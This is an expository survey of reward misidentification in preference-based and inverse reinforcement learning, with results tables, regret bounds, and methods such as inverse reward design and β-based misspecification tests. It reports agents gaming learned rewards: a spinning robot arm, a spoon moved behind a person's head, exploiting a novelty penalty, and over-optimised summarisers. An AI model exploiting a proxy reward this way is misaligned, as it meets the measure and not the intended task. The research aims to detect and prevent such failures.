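### Rewards learned from preferences

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied errors that arise during learning. They fitted a neural network to comparisons recording which of two trajectories was better, instead of to demonstrations. They modeled each comparison as a Boltzmann choice based on the trajectories' total rewards, with β = 1.

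The comparisons came from a known true reward, so Tien and colleagues could check the results. For their largest dataset, they generated 324 trajectories, ranging in quality from expert to random, and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward.

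| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward collected | True reward collected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the first agent collected more learned reward than the second but far less true reward. The worse behaviour scores higher under the learned reward, so poor training of the agent cannot explain the failure.

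The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast joints had gone with high reward slightly more often than chance, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produces much higher speeds than usual, so even a small weight yields a large reward. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Almost every training trajectory had approached from the front, where moving further in one direction always brings the spoon closer. The network therefore learned the right feature in the wrong form, rewarding movement in that direction instead of a shorter distance to the mouth.

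Larger datasets did not reliably help. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 percent. Success at scratching never passed 2 percent, and the true reward for reaching was lowest with the largest dataset. Results were better for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. With the two larger datasets, its learned reward roughly matched the true one.

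Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these were the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The arm's performance improved almost linearly as they removed these features. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the main error there came from a feature that did belong in the reward.

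Noisy preferences also made behaviour worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. One simulated person made Boltzmann choices with β at 1 and mislabelled about 3 percent of the pairs. The learner's model used the same choice rule, so behaviour got worse even though the model of the person was correct. In some cases, a network with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5 percent accuracy that had trained on less data.

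Tien and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one, using a measure that ignores differences due to shaping. The result depended on which states they compared, which shows why accuracy was misleading. In the feeding task, on states from the training data, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165). On states that agents visited while training on a reward, the one learned from noisy preferences was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

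Their test of partial observation is the closest to the missing laptop. In the feeding task, they hid the information about the food from the reward network, although the preferences still depended on it. The resulting agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent with the full set of inputs. The network had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth and on a joint angle that did not matter. An agent that also could not observe the food, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the damage came from hiding the information from the reward network.

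The scratching task failed for another reason. A scratch requires contact with the itch, movement away from the last point of contact, and limited force. The network received all of these measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect preferences. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. This casts doubt on whether a network will learn any composite feature it needs through ordinary training.

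They also tried to keep the agent close to the training data by penalising states that a second network classified as unfamiliar. Performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

Developers use the same kind of data to train language models. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which a summarisation system that optimised its learned reward too far wrote summaries that people judged worse. That result and those for the three robots all concern preference learning.

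Learning a reward from demonstrations rather than comparisons could make these errors more or less likely. Expert demonstrations contain few examples of bad behaviour, so they leave more of the reward undetermined than comparisons that include random trajectories. But many methods of inverse reinforcement learning lower the reward wherever their own planner goes more often than the expert. They would remove a reward for spinning, because the planner would start to spin and the expert never does. This correction covers only the environment and agent used in training, so a reward can still fail afterwards, as Finn and colleagues found when they trained a new pouring controller on the cost function they had already learned.

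### Data that separate true features from false ones

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks whose training data contain a deliberate false correlation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there end with still water, so the learned reward may favour still water, which an agent can get by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal's position or colour is the same in 90 percent of the training environments and varies in testing.

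Their remedy, called IMPEC, chooses which trajectories a person should compare.

1. Pick the trajectory whose place in a ranking would most reduce the uncertainty about the network's weights.
2. Ask the person to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear.
3. Work out from that place how it compares with every other trajectory in the ranking, and retrain the network on all of these comparisons.

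The table gives the average true return over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door, usually the upper one | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

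The spreads in the middle column are large because some runs learned the true goal and others the false one, even with the same method and task. The average depends mostly on how many runs learned each goal. IMPEC failed less often, but with five runs per task, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the noise in the preferences low. One wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and create many wrong comparisons, which is a concern given how noise affected the feeding task.

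Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested wrong features in inverse reinforcement learning itself. In their simulation, one agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones. Another, the follower, runs the heating and cooling according to its own reward, which penalises temperature deviations in each zone and use of the controls. The leader infers this reward from the follower's behaviour to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building. The table gives the leader's average return; values closer to zero are better.

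| Leader's model of the follower's reward | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.59 |
| Wrong basis: squares of temperatures only, although the true reward also has products of two zones' temperatures | −128.40 to −129.45 |
| Three features that vary little in the data, fixed at wrong weights | −129.94 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.84 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.92 |
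| Three features with the largest weights, fixed at their true values | −141.43 |
| Follower's response ignored | −153.21 |

The redundant features did little harm, unlike the distractors in the reaching task. A likely reason is that the leader keeps changing the building, so it observes the follower under many different dynamics and accidental correlations have less chance to persist. The method also discards combinations of weights that the data hardly determine, which is why, according to Kusaka and colleagues, the features with wrong fixed weights did so little harm.

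The other rows show that, in these tests, a higher return for the leader does not mean a more accurate reward. Using a wrong basis did not lower the return, and the largest drop among the altered models came from fixing the heaviest features at their true weights. A leader that received the follower's exact reward earned even less in the wrong-basis test, between −155.81 and −171.38. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the steepness of the true reward, which makes the leader's updates unstable, whereas the learned reward is smoother. The test also does not show whether any of these learned rewards would produce the follower's behaviour in a different kind of building.

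## Limiting the loss when features may be missing, from 2017

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the true reward to be exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. If the list is only nearly good enough, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose the best weighted sum differs from the true reward by at most e in any state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) + d(s), where d(s) lies between −e and e.

Take a learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. The weighted sum contributes at most ε to the difference between their values, as before. The rest of the difference is

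E[d(s₀) + γd(s₁) + γ²d(s₂) + …] for the expert, minus the same quantity for the learner.

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), each of these two quantities lies between −e/(1 − γ) and e/(1 − γ). They can therefore differ by at most 2e/(1 − γ), and the learner's loss compared with the expert is at most

ε + 2e/(1 − γ).

If the expert is optimal, this also bounds the regret. With γ at 0.95, e at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.05. The largest possible return is 20 if no reward exceeds 1, so the learner could lose about a fifth of it. More demonstrations can reduce only ε, because the other 4 comes from the features.

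No better bound is possible from e alone. For example, two places can have identical features while the true reward is 0.1 above the weighted sum in one and 0.1 below it in the other. If the expert stays in the first place and the learner in the second, the learner matches every feature exactly but gets 0.2 less reward than the expert at each step, or 4 less in total.

Abbeel and Ng did not give the constant in this bound. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire called e the representation error of the features and included the term 2e/(1 − γ) in their guarantee.

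The maximum over states can be pessimistic because one badly described state sets e, even if nobody visits it. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a regret bound that uses the expected error instead. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that when agents learn a policy from a fixed dataset, every method's worst-case regret still depends on how closely the reward class can approximate the true reward.

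One way to make e zero is to give every state its own feature. According to *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, this makes the assumption of a known feature list harmless in discrete environments, but in continuous ones the learned reward is only as good as the chosen features. Adding features also requires more demonstrations, because the number needed in Abbeel and Ng's formula grows slightly faster than the number of features.

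Nobody can calculate e without knowing the true reward, and its value depends on the environment. In room 1 of the rug and laptop example, the rug covers exactly the steps beside the laptop, so a learner with features for steps and rug has an e of zero. Room 2 has bare floor beside a laptop, where a step has a reward of −6, and ordinary bare floor, where a step has a reward of −1. Both kinds of floor have the same features, so any weighted sum is wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them. The bound also assumes the learner matches the expert's features in the environment where it acts, and a learner that has seen only room 1 has not done that in room 2.

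### Features that only the teacher sees

The number e does not show which missing feature matters most. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studied a teacher whose reward is w·φ(s), where the weight vector w has length 1, and a learner that observes only Aφ(s). The matrix A is the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, it deletes some features and keeps the rest.

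A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w) = max w·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

The teaching risk is the most the true reward can change when the features move by one unit in a direction the learner cannot see. If A only deletes features, the teaching risk is the length of the part of w that belongs to the deleted features. In the rug and laptop example, the weights are −1 for a step, −5 for the laptop and 0 for the rug, so w has length √26, or about 5.10, before it is scaled to length 1. If the laptop is the only unseen feature, the teaching risk is 5/5.10, or about 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. It would be 0.20 if steps were the only unseen feature, and 0 if the rug were.

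Haug and colleagues' main theorem covers a learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε on the features it observes. Its loss compared with the teacher is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w) · D.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector perpendicular to the invisible directions, and it equals 1 if A only deletes features. The proof separates the difference between the teacher's and learner's feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A) and adds at most its own length to the loss, because w has length 1. The invisible part has length at most D and adds at most ρ times its length.

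Consider a room with two routes of 4 steps over bare floor, one of which passes a laptop for 2 steps. A learner without the laptop feature cannot tell the routes apart, so it may match a teacher who avoids the laptop and still take the route past it. D is 2 and the bound is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, which is 10 in the original units. The loss is also 10, so the bound is exact.

In room 1, D is 4.90, which gives a very loose bound of 24.5 in the original units. But the routes have 4 and 8 steps, so a learner that matches the teacher's average number of steps must take each route as often as the teacher does and loses nothing. The theorem does not use such links between seen and unseen features.

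Under this kind of mismatch, an optimal policy is not always the best one to demonstrate. One of Haug and colleagues' examples has five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher moves right and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. The learner can match the teacher on the one feature it sees by moving left instead, for an average of −0.75. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it averages only 0.25, but the worst policy the learner could match it with averages −0.25.

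Demonstrations alone therefore can't guarantee a good result, so Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features. This might mean telling a human learner that some quantity matters, or installing a sensor on a robot. The teacher has a fixed list of teachable features and proceeds as follows.

1. For each feature on the list, calculate what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. Teach the feature that gives the lowest risk.
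3. Let the learner match the teacher's behaviour on all the features it now sees, and go back to step 1.

If a learner in the rug and laptop example starts with no features, its teaching risk is 1. Teaching it the rug feature would leave the risk at 1, teaching it the steps feature would lower the risk to 0.98, and teaching it the laptop feature would lower the risk to 0.20. The procedure teaches the laptop feature first and the steps feature second. The risk is then zero, so the learner doesn't need the rug feature.

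Haug and colleagues tested this on 20-by-20 grids with random rewards, a feature for each two-by-two block, and 70 teachable features. Across 100 runs, learners performed significantly better than when the teacher picked features at random. They did slightly worse than with a teacher who simulated a round of training for every candidate feature, but that teacher must know the learner's algorithm and needs far more computing time. Learners with a fairly high teaching risk often performed well, so the theorem's bound was usually pessimistic in these grids too.

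To calculate the teaching risk, the teacher must know the true weights and what the learner can see. The measure suits a teacher who knows that laptops matter and is deciding whether to pay for a laptop detector.

The theorem also requires the learner's features to be linear functions of the teacher's. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) extends the analysis to learners that can choose between several partial views of the expert. If the views together contain enough information, matching the expert in all of them is sufficient, though small mismatches can grow by a factor of 1/σ. With non-linear views, the loss can be unlimited even if the learner matches the expert perfectly in every view and the views lose no information. Suppose the reward depends on a distance x and the learner observes x². A policy that always keeps a distance of 5 and one that spends half its time at 1 and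 half at 7 both have an average x² of 25, but their average distances are 5 and 4.

### A written reward as evidence

Often nobody knows the true weights, but someone has written a reward that worked where they tried it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating such a reward as evidence about the true one instead of as its definition. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the intended training environment earns high true reward. Two candidates for the true reward that call for the same behaviour in that environment are then equally consistent with what the designer wrote.

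Let w̃ be the written weights, w the true ones, and φ̃ the expected feature counts of an agent that follows w̃ in the training environment. The designer makes a Boltzmann choice among possible rewards, so

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each candidate for the true weights is

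P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, its probability before anyone sees the written reward.

Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for each possible written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a random sample of written rewards or by replacing Z(w) with the corresponding term from maximum entropy learning. The second method amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃.

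Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 per step for a building without any laptops. Every route there has a laptop count of zero, so the laptop's weight has no effect on φ̃ or on Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. A robot that took the written reward literally would instead use a weight of exactly zero.

### Planning under an uncertain reward

The uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward, because this is equivalent to planning with the average weights. If the prior for the laptop's weight is symmetric around zero, the average is zero and the robot walks straight past the laptop. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

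maximise, over trajectories ξ, the minimum of w·φ(ξ) over the sampled weights w.

Suppose the robot is in room 1 and, for simplicity, that the rug's weight is known to be zero. The long route has a total penalty of 8. The short route has a worst-case total penalty of 4 + 2p, where p is the largest laptop penalty in the sample. The robot takes the long route if p is more than 2 and walks past the laptop otherwise, so its caution depends on the prior.

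A second version takes the minimum separately at each step, which is more pessimistic because a different reward can apply to each step. It did better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because a small sample can easily contain one bad weight for each kind of terrain, but rarely contains a single reward that is bad for all of them. The result also depends on which features count as zero. Adding the same number to a feature in every trajectory doesn't change the best policy for a known reward, but it can change which trajectory has the best worst case. Of the reference points they tried, the average features in the training environment worked best.

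They tested the method in a simulated grid world with grass, dirt, targets and lava. The designer's training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They compared the method with a robot that followed the written reward literally, and recorded how often each robot entered lava under four conditions.

- The robot has an indicator for lava, but the training map contains none, so the written weight on it is arbitrary.
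- The robot has two sensors that agree on all terrain in training. Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
- The robot gets 50 raw measurements whose distribution depends on the terrain. The written reward is a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and targets.
- The written reward uses the output of a classifier that recognises only grass, dirt and targets.

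The cautious robot entered lava less often. When the sensor readings conflicted, it preferred targets that both sensors detected. With raw measurements, the results were much like those with indicators, although the designer had forgotten lava and nobody had defined a feature for it. Lava produces unusual measurements, and many rewards that match on familiar terrain differ on those measurements. Every method did much worse with the classifier, partly because it often labelled at least one lava cell as a target.

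The relevant feature must affect the robot's inputs, though it does not need a name, and some reward in the class must come close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not expect the method to perform well if terrain were described by its red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of three colour values probably cannot represent the true reward. If the inputs contain no trace of a laptop, all the sampled rewards give the floor beside it an ordinary value, so nothing makes the robot cautious there. The experiments used simulated designers, so they do not show whether people make the kind of errors the method assumes.

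Caution can also lead to the wrong choice when the feature is represented. Suppose the designer wrote a rug penalty of 5 for room 1, and the robot's sample includes two explanations: a rug penalty of 5 with no laptop penalty, and a laptop penalty of 5 with no rug penalty. In room 2, the short route past the laptop costs 4 under the first explanation and 14 under the second, while the long route over the rug costs 18 under the first and 8 under the second. The robot takes the short route because its worst case is 14 rather than 18, and it loses 6 if the second explanation is correct. If a 12-step route avoided both the rug and the laptop, the robot would take it and lose 4 instead.

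Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they suggest asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this line of work. It allows any set of possible true rewards that has a prior and a practical way to approximate the posterior, so the set need not match the rewards a designer can write.

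Syed and Schapire had used worst-case planning for apprenticeship learning ten years earlier. Their algorithm is told whether each feature is good or bad but not how much it matters, and it finds the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable weights. In a driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this expert, whereas Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions. This protection depends on the designer specifying that collisions are bad, so it does not extend to harms missing from the list of features.

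Later methods offer intermediate levels of caution. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximises a user-chosen mix of expected return and conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few percent of rewards in the posterior. The paper reports better overall performance than methods based only on the worst case or only on the average. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends this to continuous movements and unknown dynamics.

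*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this effect with a small grid in which the reward of one tile is uncertain, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After learning from the demonstrations, an agent that plans with the average reward assigns a value of 8.0 to crossing the tile and 5.2 to going round it, so it crosses. If the agent uses the average minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so the agent goes round. This is possible because its reward model identifies which tile is uncertain.

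*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, defined as those sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Someone has to decide how strong a correlation to assume, and the protection depends on that assumption being right.

### A high quantile of the regret

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used demonstrations to estimate how much a policy might lose. Their method works for any policy, however it was produced, whereas cautious planning chooses a policy without estimating its possible loss.

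1. Use Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method to draw many rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and calculate the regret of the policy under test.
3. Sort the regrets from lowest to highest.
4. Report a high quantile, such as the value that 95 percent of the regrets fall below, with a small margin for sampling error.

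With 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the margin raises the bound from the 950th smallest regret to the 961st. Without the scaling, multiplying a reward by ten would also multiply the regret by ten.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. They compared it with a bound derived from a formula by Syed and Schapire. The tested policies came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table shows the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true regret, and how often the bound held.

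| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99 percent quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's formula | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so the older bound gives no information at these sample sizes. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the 95 percent quantile is with one demonstration.

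In a driving simulator, they used the bound to rank three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. They compared it with a simpler bound, the largest difference between the policy and the demonstration on any one feature.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature differences | 95 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
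| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The simpler bound ranks the safe policy last. That policy keeps to the right, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the two differ mainly in their use of lanes. The quantile accounts for the demonstrator steering away from cars, which makes rewards that put more weight on lanes than on collisions improbable.

The bound was less reliable when the behavioural model was wrong. In one test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 percent of the time. The bound was highly accurate for β above 1 and up to 10, but with β at 50, the method treated mistakes as deliberate choices and the bound often fell below the true regret.

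### When the bound fails

In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same class that the learner assumed, so the 98 percent figure does not show what happens when a feature is missing. The two rooms illustrate that case. Suppose the learner with features for steps and rug watches many crossings of room 1, so that every reward it samples has a rug penalty close to 5. The short route in room 2 is best under all of these rewards, so the policy of taking it has zero regret under each of them. The 95 and 99.9 percent quantiles are therefore both zero, while the true regret is 6.

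If the laptop is in the class, the bound gives a useful warning. The demonstrations show only that the two penalties add up to 5, so we can treat every split as equally likely. With a laptop penalty of l, the short route in room 2 has a total penalty of 4 + 2l and the long one has a total penalty of 8 + 2(5 − l). The regret of the short route is therefore 4l − 14 if l is above 3.5, and zero otherwise. Its 95 percent quantile is 5 and its 99 percent quantile is 5.8. Both are slightly below the true regret of 6 because the true split is at the extreme end of the posterior, and a quantile bound leaves out the worst few percent of the rewards that fit the data.

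Several later methods use such bounds to decide which demonstrations to request, or when to stop. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) requests the demonstrations that should lower Brown and Niekum's bound the most. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot stops requesting demonstrations once its bound is low enough. In a user study, robots reached the performance their users wanted without needing too many demonstrations.

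*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the starting states for demonstrations to try to keep regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It does this by learning whether a single action could lose ε(1 − γ) or more in any state, where γ is the discount factor. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.95, each action must lose less than 0.05, which keeps the total discounted loss below 1.

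All of these methods depend on the reward class. The learner without the laptop feature would calculate zero regret for the short route in room 2 and conclude that it needs no more demonstrations, even though a single crossing of room 2 would contradict its prediction.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead relaxes the assumption that the expert acts on the true reward. It shows that if the expert's reward is close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual estimation error. An error in β is a simple case, since it only rescales the reward. But both rewards must be in the class, so the result does not cover a feature that the class cannot express.

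*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) applies quantile bounds to Atari games, using features that a neural network learns from the screen. Its method can draw tens of thousands of rewards from the posterior within minutes on an ordinary laptop, and its bounds ranked policies accurately. The paper cautions that the bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly enough and the preferences are accurate. It leaves the problem of detecting missing relevant features to future work.

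## Detecting that no available reward explains the behaviour, from 2018

A learner with features for steps and rug but none for the laptop predicts that the person will take the short route in room 2, and gives the long route almost no probability. When the person takes the long route, a Bayesian learner uses that observation only to choose among the rewards it already has, without checking whether its list of features is wrong.

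In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot could start to detect that it has the wrong features or a wrong assumption about how rational a person is. From 2018 onwards, researchers developed tests for these errors on real robots and, later, on hospital records.

### Why a posterior cannot reject every reward

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The division discards information about whether any of the rewards fitted the behaviour well.

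Suppose the learner fixes β and the penalty per step at 1. It considers only two rug penalties, 0 and 5, and assigns them equal prior probability. The person crosses each room once and takes the long route both times.

| Rug penalty | Probability of long route, room 1 | Probability of long route, room 2 | Both together | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.00032 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.9975 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 0.003 |

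The learner now assigns a probability of 99.7 percent to a rug penalty of 0, although the two choices had a combined probability of only about 1 in 3,100 under that reward. If both candidate rewards had made the choices a thousand times more likely, the posterior would be the same. More crossings of the two rooms would only raise the probability assigned to a penalty of 0.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed the same effect on a simulated robot arm. A person steers the arm, and the robot infers which goal in its set the person wants and helps to reach it. The researchers made the arm follow the best path to a goal outside that set. No goal in the set explained this path well, but one explained it better than the others, so its posterior probability quickly went to 1. A robot that shared control according to this posterior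 would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong goal.

### Inferring β together with the weights

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that uses β, which measures how consistently a person chooses the better option. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the weights, and treat a low β under every possible set of weights as a sign that a feature is missing. They first applied the test to people pushing a robot while it moves. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to full demonstrations, which are the simpler case.

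Let f(x) be the feature totals of a trajectory x, and let the weights w be costs, so that a lower w·f(x) is better. The probability of a demonstration is

P(x | w, β) = exp(−β w·f(x)) / Z(w, β),

where Z(w, β) adds up the same exponential over all trajectories. The robot keeps a belief b(w, β) about every pair of weights and β, and updates it after each demonstration:

new b(w, β) = P(x | w, β) · b(w, β) / (the sum of this product over all pairs).

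These probabilities also add up to 1, so the robot still cannot reject every pair. But the pairs now include some with β near 0, which describe a person who picks trajectories almost at random. These pairs serve as a "none of the above" option. When β is 0, every set of weights gives the demonstration the same probability, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's belief about the weights.

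Doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the value of β is meaningful only if the size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict w to length 1. The robot flags the input as unexplained if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every w. It can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on with its task.

The test works on the two rooms if the learner has seen the person cross each room equally often. The evidence about the rug then cancels out, leaving only the fact that the person always walks 4 extra steps. As long as steps are penalised, the best-fitting β is 0 whatever the rug penalty is.

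To make the calculation practical, Bobu and colleagues approximated Z with 1,500 sampled trajectories and considered only 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Their example is a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward function can use three features: the speed of the motion, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The accompanying table shows the robot's belief after each of three demonstrations, starting from a uniform prior.

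| Demonstration | Aim | Weights in the posterior | β in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed by an optimiser | Keep the cup close to the table | Concentrated on the correct ones | Highest available |
| Given by a person | Keep the cup close to the table | Correct ones most probable, with a lower peak | Moderately high |
| Computed by an optimiser | Keep the cup away from the person's body | Spread about evenly over all 19 | Lowest available |

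The last demonstration is perfect for its purpose, but the robot has no feature for distance from the person, so it classes the motion as aimless.

Twelve people then gave demonstrations on a real arm. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's available rewards accounted for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β on the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all twelve lowered the most probable β to about 1, from 100 for a single good demonstration, though the weights were still correct. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low under all weights, and combining the demonstrations put even more probability on the lowest values of β.

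The robot's list can also include a feature but define it differently from how people do. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every moment, so the best trajectory by that measure drops the cup to just above the table immediately and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot could not single out any weights from one such demonstration, but with all twelve it found the right ones with a reasonably high β.

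### Pushes on a moving robot

A person who pushes a robot expects it to respond at once, which leaves no time to update a belief over every pair of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the person first decides how the features should change and then looks for the easiest push that achieves it. The robot can then estimate β from how much effort the person wasted.

Let u be the push, as a vector of forces on the robot's joints, and let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If effort has a cost of λ times its square, the log-probability of the push is, apart from a constant,

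(k/2) log β − βλ(|u|² − |u*|²),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

With k = 2 and λ = 1, if someone pushes the arm almost straight down, the squared effort might be 1.1 when 1.0 would have lowered the cup by the same amount. The estimate is then 2/(2 × 0.1) = 10. If someone pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only by accident, the squared effort might be 5 when 1 would have been enough. The estimate is then 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so the person was probably trying to change something other than the cup's height.

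To convert β into a probability, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one thing about the robot's motion: its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They calculated what β would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). The robot uses the distributions of β in the two cases to calculate p, the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows, and updates its weights by

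new w = w − α · p · (f(pushed trajectory) − f(planned trajectory)),

where α is the learning rate. The formula for p also takes account of how well the pushed trajectory scores under the new weights. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1. Suppose a push reduces the total distance from the table by 2, and α is 0.1. With p at 1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.2. With p at 0.05, it rises by 0.01, so the robot hardly learns from a push it cannot explain.

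A user study compared this rule with the older one. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from a university campus. Ten had a technical background, and none had used the robot before. Each participant used both rules, in random order, on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each kind but not the other. Before each task, participants watched the robot's faulty motion and the motion they should teach it, then did one practice round and two recorded rounds.

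| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in features between the desired and actual motion | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
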